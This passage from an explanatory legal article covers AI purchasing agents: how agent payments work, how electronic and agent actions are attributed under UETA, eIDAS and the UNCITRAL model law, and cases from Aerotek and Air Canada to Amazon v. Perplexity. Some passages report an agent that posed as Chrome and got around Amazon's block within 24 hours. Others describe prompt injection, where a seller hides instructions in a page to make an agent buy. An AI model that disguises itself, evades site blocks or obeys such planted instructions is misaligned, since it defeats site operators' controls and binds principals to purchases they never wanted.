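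Suppose Anna reviews 1,000 orders a year, ten of them are wrong, and she notices half of those. She signs the other five, and the supplier has a valid approval for each. Careless reading makes approval a worse safeguard for P but doesn't make it easier for P to avoid paying. P could measure the problem by occasionally sending Anna deliberately altered orders and counting how many she rejects.

Signing limits in advance reduces the number of approval requests, which may help people read each one. But people can easily approve a vague limit, and it is then hard to argue about whether the agent kept to it. The newsletter TinyFish contrasts an approval that names the item, seller, price and deadline with one that asks the agent to find something good.

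### Payments in 2026

Agent payments are in use, but mostly on a small scale. In March 2026 Mastercard and the bank Santander completed what they called Europe's first live payment by an AI agent within a regulated banking framework, according to The Paypers. TinyFish reports that Visa announced agent purchases at European merchants in July, involving more than 30 card issuers.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa on November 13, after withdrawing its own checkout service, Instant Checkout, in March. The wallet requires a security check for every purchase and hides the card details from the agent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The user's approval covers only the seller, items, amount and delivery details on the screen, and the user must approve again if an important detail changes. Only US subscribers of ChatGPT Pro can use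 the wallet. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), OpenAI expects to let users delegate more over time, although some retailers ban agents altogether.

AP2 is further from everyday use. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping standard that Google and Shopify helped build, has an optional AP2 extension. Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) specifies that once a seller and an agent agree to use the extension, neither can go back to an unsigned checkout. This prevents an attacker from avoiding the checks by requesting an unsigned checkout.

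A supplier may find it hard to use mandates in a card dispute even if it has kept them all. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a buyer authorized an agent to do. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a framework for sharing it. For now, the supplier may itself have to send the mandates to the card issuer and explain what they prove.

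## Whose act it was: how the law attributes electronic and agent actions

If P had agreed to pay for the desks by invoice, no card network would decide who bears the loss. The supplier would have to convince a court that the order was P's act. Lawyers call this issue attribution. Courts have settled many attribution disputes over people's electronic signatures, and legislators wrote rules for automated ordering long before language models could place orders.

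### The American statute

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which the Uniform Law Commission, a body that drafts state laws, completed in 1999. Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". No technology is compulsory or conclusive, and a party may prove the act in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure reliably identifies whoever is behind a record. Security procedures include passwords, codes, encryption and telephone callbacks. According to the drafters' official comments, a weak procedure is still evidence, but a court may give it little weight. The supplier could therefore rely on a signed mandate, a delegation token, an email thread or a note of a phone call.

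Section 14 covers "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract for their users even if nobody on either side knew of it or read the terms. A program and a person can also form one. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

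The comments treat an electronic agent as a tool, despite the name, and generally hold its user responsible for the results. One example is a computer that sends a purchase order when stock runs low. The drafters also thought artificial intelligence might one day let programs act autonomously, and they left courts free to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

So P can't escape the order for desks merely because none of its employees read it. But section 14 doesn't settle whether P was using O's agent to buy or only to collect a quotation. The statute also gives little help to a firm whose own software makes a mistake. Section 10 lets an individual undo some mistakes made while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, such as typing 400 instead of 40 into a shop's ordering system that gives no chance to correct it. It has no equivalent rule for a buyer whose own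 agent enters the wrong number.

### Presumptions in Europe and a model law from the UN

The EU's eIDAS regulation of 2014 ranks electronic signatures by how they were made. A qualified electronic signature requires a certified signing device and a certificate from a supervised provider that has checked the signer's identity. It has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature throughout the EU. Courts can't reject other electronic signatures just because they are electronic, but whoever relies on one may have more to prove.

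National laws add presumptions. A German court treats a declaration with a qualified signature as genuine unless the facts raise serious doubt that the key's owner made it, and French law presumes such a signature reliable unless someone proves otherwise. Under eIDAS, only a human being can be a signatory. A company uses an electronic seal instead, and the regulation itself presumes that data with a qualified seal are unaltered and come from the company named.

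This changes who has to prove what. If P's ordering system had sealed the order in Germany, P would have to produce evidence that the order came from somewhere else. Under UETA, the supplier would have to prove that it came from P. A seal still wouldn't show that anyone at P wanted desks. Most agent signatures would not qualify. Those that O's software adds to web requests, for example, would qualify only if O also had a qualified certificate and device.

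UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts model trade laws, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Under article 7, the parties to a contract attribute an automated system's actions by any procedure they have agreed on. If they haven't agreed on one, article 7 attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. P uses O's agent to buy furniture, so a purchase would normally be P's act even though O runs the software.

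Article 8 makes an exception: the other party can't rely on an action that the system's user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that the user could not have expected it. An order for 4,000 desks from a firm that has always bought a dozen might qualify, but an order for 40 probably wouldn't. The exception would also apply to a seller that hid an instruction in its web page to make the agent buy. But a model law has no force until a country enacts it.

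### Two employers with electronic signatures

Ernesto Ruiz, a technician at the car dealership group Moss Bros., sued his employer over wages. Moss Bros. asked the court to send the dispute to arbitration and produced an agreement with Ruiz's name, the words "Electronic Signature" and a date and time. Ruiz did not recall signing it. The company's business manager declared that Ruiz had signed it, and later added that employees used a unique login ID and password to sign such forms.

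In *Ruiz v. Moss Bros. Auto Group* (2014), a California appeals court applied section 9 and found the manager's evidence insufficient because the manager had never explained how the name and time came to be on the form, or why only someone using Ruiz's ID and password could have put them there. The court said that authenticating an electronic signature is not a heavy burden, so a few more sentences from a witness who understood the system might have been enough.

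The employer in *Aerotek v. Boyd* (2021) gave that explanation. Four workers had sued Aerotek, a staffing company, for racial discrimination and retaliation. They agreed that they had completed its online hiring application but swore they had never seen the arbitration agreement. An Aerotek manager testified that each applicant created a user ID, a password and security questions, that nobody could finish the application without signing every required document, and that the system recorded the time of each signature. The records included a timestamp for each worker's signature on the agreement.

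The Texas Supreme Court held that the workers' bare denials could not outweigh this evidence and ordered arbitration. One justice dissented, arguing that the trial judge had heard both sides and was entitled to believe the workers. The dissent has some force, since a well-designed system can malfunction and an employee will seldom have any evidence except a denial. But under the majority's approach, somebody who disputes a well-documented signature has to point to a flaw in the procedure or evidence of misuse.

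The furniture supplier will therefore need both the signed mandate and a witness who can explain who received the key, what the approval screen showed and why nobody else could have signed.

Agents weaken the evidence that worked for Aerotek. The company's argument depended on each password being used only by its owner, which is no longer true once Anna gives hers to an agent. P may well be bound anyway, because Anna chose to use the tool, but the supplier would need other evidence of what she asked it to do. An agent can also click through every mandatory step without anybody reading the documents. Timestamps one second apart on a dozen screens would suggest that this had happened.

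### A claim of identity without the signature

Craig Wright, whose emails a linguist analysed in the *Kleiman* case, claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin. The Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), a group of cryptocurrency and technology companies, sued in London for a ruling that he was not. Wright could have supported his claim directly by publicly signing a new message with a private key for one of Bitcoin's earliest blocks. This would have shown that he controlled a key that must once have belonged to Nakamoto.

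He never did. In 2016 he gave private demonstrations to a few people, but experts at the trial explained how someone could have staged them. That year he also published what looked like a signature, but readers soon found he had copied it from a 2009 Bitcoin transaction. He said he had destroyed the drive that held the keys.

In *COPA v Wright* (2024), Mr Justice Mellor called the evidence against Wright overwhelming and found that Wright had forged documents on a large scale. Wright had produced source files that he said had generated the original Bitcoin paper. He kept the files in Overleaf, an online editor, and its records showed that he had changed them in November 2023, a few months before the trial.

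A fresh signature would have been strong evidence, but it would have proved control of a key rather than authorship, since Nakamoto could have given the key away or had it stolen. The lack of a signature wasn't decisive either, because a genuine inventor might have lost the keys. The court decided the case largely on the documents, and Overleaf's records were so damaging partly because Wright couldn't alter them. If P and O disagree about what Anna typed, a log that only O has been able to edit will be weaker evidence than a copy that P or a third party received at the time.

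### Air Canada's chatbot

After a grandmother's death in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. This was wrong, as a page linked in the answer showed, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" because the airline seemed to treat the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

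In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether the words came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and the airline had not supplied the part of its fare rules that it relied on.

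Tribunal decisions of this kind don't bind other courts, and this one was based on negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which somebody reasonably relies. The reasoning would still apply to an agent's claims about itself. If O's agent tells the supplier that it is buying for P when its customer is really Q, the supplier has a plausible claim against O for the loss, regardless of the model's internal state.

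### How the Comet dispute began

*Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI* raised an earlier question than who must pay, namely who enters the shop. Comet, Perplexity's web browser, runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional Assistant that can shop for the user. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, set out the company's account of what happened:

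1. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through Amazon accounts that it managed itself. When Amazon objected, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms.
2. In August 2025, Amazon detected Comet's agent in customers' accounts. The browser was identifying itself as Google Chrome.
3. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, as Amazon's conditions of use require. Perplexity refused.
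4. Amazon blocked the agent. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

Amazon also complained in the letter that Comet might choose a worse price or delivery method and was vulnerable to prompt injection. Amazon sued on November 4, its first lawsuit against an AI company over shopping agents, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

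Perplexity answered that users' login details stayed on their own devices, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported, and that Amazon was more interested in showing people advertisements. Amazon is also developing its own shopping assistants, so both companies' concern for customers was partly self-interested.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Search Engine Journal). The order barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to delete customer data the agents had collected there, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

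The main precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the platform could revoke a company's access even though users had shared their passwords with the company. The company then broke the law by continuing to access the platform after a cease-and-desist letter.

The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it on March 17, the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

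### Browser, lockpick or borrowed key

Both sides argued by analogy. Perplexity likened the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which fills in an address and card details at checkout (Rijo (2026), *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). In its opening brief, Perplexity argued that an agent told to shop does nothing different from a person using a browser (Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026)).

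Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. Its complaint had argued that a trespass is no more lawful when the intruder uses code instead of a lockpick. Amazon also argued that the user's computer made no difference because the agent ran on Perplexity's system and sent and received traffic from there, even if that traffic passed through the user's machine, according to MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025).

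At the June 2026 hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that the case largely depended on finding the right analogy. Judge John Hinderaker, also on the panel, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to Brittain in *US appeals court tests limits of 1986 computer fraud law*.

### The ruling of August 4, 2026

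The panel avoided choosing an analogy and instead followed the data. It relied on a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group, and four other organizations. The steps, as Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets them out, are these:

1. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it.
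2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it, with the user's instructions, to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers reply with the next operation to perform on the page.
4. The browser sends any resulting request to Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

The judges then considered whether Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers, which the Supreme Court has defined as entering a system or part of one. They concluded that Perplexity hadn't entered directly, because its servers had no contact with Amazon's. It also hadn't entered by using the Assistant as its tool, because the user was the one who entered, with the Assistant's help. The Assistant couldn't be the violator either, because the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the panel read "whoever" to mean a person, which can include a company but not software.

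Because the CFAA is also a criminal law, the panel resolved any ambiguity against liability. Amazon's reading might have exposed ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the evidence of harm was also weak, partly because shoppers who chose the Assistant would probably blame it, not Amazon, for a poor purchase. The panel cancelled the injunction and sent the case back to the district court.

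The second step of the reasoning is the most open to challenge. Perplexity's servers chose the clicks, and the panel accepted that the Assistant did more than a browser extension in an earlier case, which had passively collected data already sent to users. Judge Tung's comparison with a borrowed key would have supported the opposite result. The panel based its decision on where the connection to Amazon began, but the same model could make the same choices from a cloud server.

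The panel acknowledged that its ruling was narrow, writing that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It considered only "access" under two hacking laws, on the facts before it, and decided only whether Amazon was likely to win. It left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. Cooley adds that the answer could differ for an agent with more autonomy or one whose company contacts the website directly. Because the court decided who accessed the site, it didn't need to decide whether the access was authorized, which is the main issue in most web-scraping cases, as ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes.

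The ruling doesn't cover O's purchasing agent if the agent runs on O's servers and contacts the supplier's site from there. O might then be "accessing" the site under the CFAA, while P would still be the buyer under UETA. The CFAA is a hacking law and UETA is a contract law, and they use different tests, so one order can count as the act of two different companies.

### What has happened since

The panel wrote in a footnote that its ruling didn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service for users. Ropes & Gray points to an earlier dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, which collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. hiQ won an important CFAA ruling in the Ninth Circuit but later lost on breach of LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

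The footnote also leaves users exposed to legal risk. In a comment on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against them. If the shopper accessed Amazon's computers, the shopper may also have broken its rules. Goldman sees no easy answer, because people can't be expected to check whether they have permission to visit every site, but shops have good reasons to be able to refuse visitors.

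On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to FindLaw. The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes Amazon's new approach as relying on contract law rather than hacking law.

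So far, only Amazon has made this accusation. But the August ruling depended on the finding that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so logs showing that they did would remove the basis for the ruling. As with the employers' signature systems and Wright's files, the machine's records may matter more than how either side describes them.

Around the same time, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, and showed its users a notice that an unauthorized AI agent was violating the conditions of use. Amazon compared such agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and accept it when a restaurant refuses to take part. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use stored passwords and payment details without seeing them. Constantin notes that the two companies are also business partners.

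### What no court has yet decided

No court seems to have ruled on whether a delegation chain or a signed mandate proves that a principal authorized an agent's purchase. Such a record would probably qualify as a security procedure under section 9, and its weight would then depend on the kind of explanation that Aerotek gave and Moss Bros. didn't. A judge would have to hear how P's server decided to issue the token, who could have stolen the agent's key, and how quickly the supplier would have learned if P had withdrawn authorization.

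The token exchange standard bars the supplier from acting on a chain's earlier entries, but a court could still read them afterwards to find out where an instruction went wrong.

No court has squarely decided who bears the loss when a language-model agent exceeds its authority. Ordinary agency law offers a starting point, but it was written for people. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of their users, not as legal agents. In the purchase of the desks, O is a company, so it could be P's legal agent, and the software would be O's tool.

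When a human agent goes beyond the principal's instructions, the principal is often still bound through apparent authority. This requires that the outsider reasonably believed the agent had authority, and that the belief came from something the principal said or did. Suppose P's token allows $5,000 but Anna privately told O's agent to spend no more than $2,000. The token is P's own statement to the supplier, so P would probably have to pay for $4,800 worth of desks and then try to recover the excess from O. The result would probably be the same if Anna had asked only for a quotation but the token permitted orders. Without a token, the supplier would have only the agent's word for its authority, and an agent generally can't create apparent authority merely by claiming it.

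Prompt injection is harder to classify. An order placed with P's stolen password isn't P's act, while an order caused by P's badly configured software usually is. An order from a hijacked agent resembles both, because P chose the agent and its credentials are valid, but it is following a stranger's instructions. UETA's drafters foresaw claims that a hacker had intervened and expected security procedures to help refute them, but a hijacked agent passes those procedures. The supplier would have a stronger case if it had no part in the attack and no reason to suspect one.

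The closest appellate decision on misbehaving software may be *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), from Singapore. After a fault at the currency exchange Quoine, automated programs traded ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing among other things that they were a mistake the other side must have known about. The Court of Appeal ruled against Quoine. The majority reasoned that programs have no knowledge, so the court should ask what the programmer knew or expected. But it stressed that these programs were deterministic, meaning they always gave the same output for the same input. An agent built on a language model usually isn't deterministic, and perhaps nobody at O imagined the order it placed.

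Until a court decides such a case, P and the supplier can agree on the rule themselves. Under UETA, the effect of an electronic record depends partly on the parties' agreement, and article 7 of the Model Law gives priority to a procedure the parties have agreed on. The terms of P's trade account could provide that any order signed with a listed key and within a stated limit counts as P's until P reports the key stolen or withdraws the agent's approval. P would then bear the risk of a hijacked agent up to that limit, so it might want a lower one.
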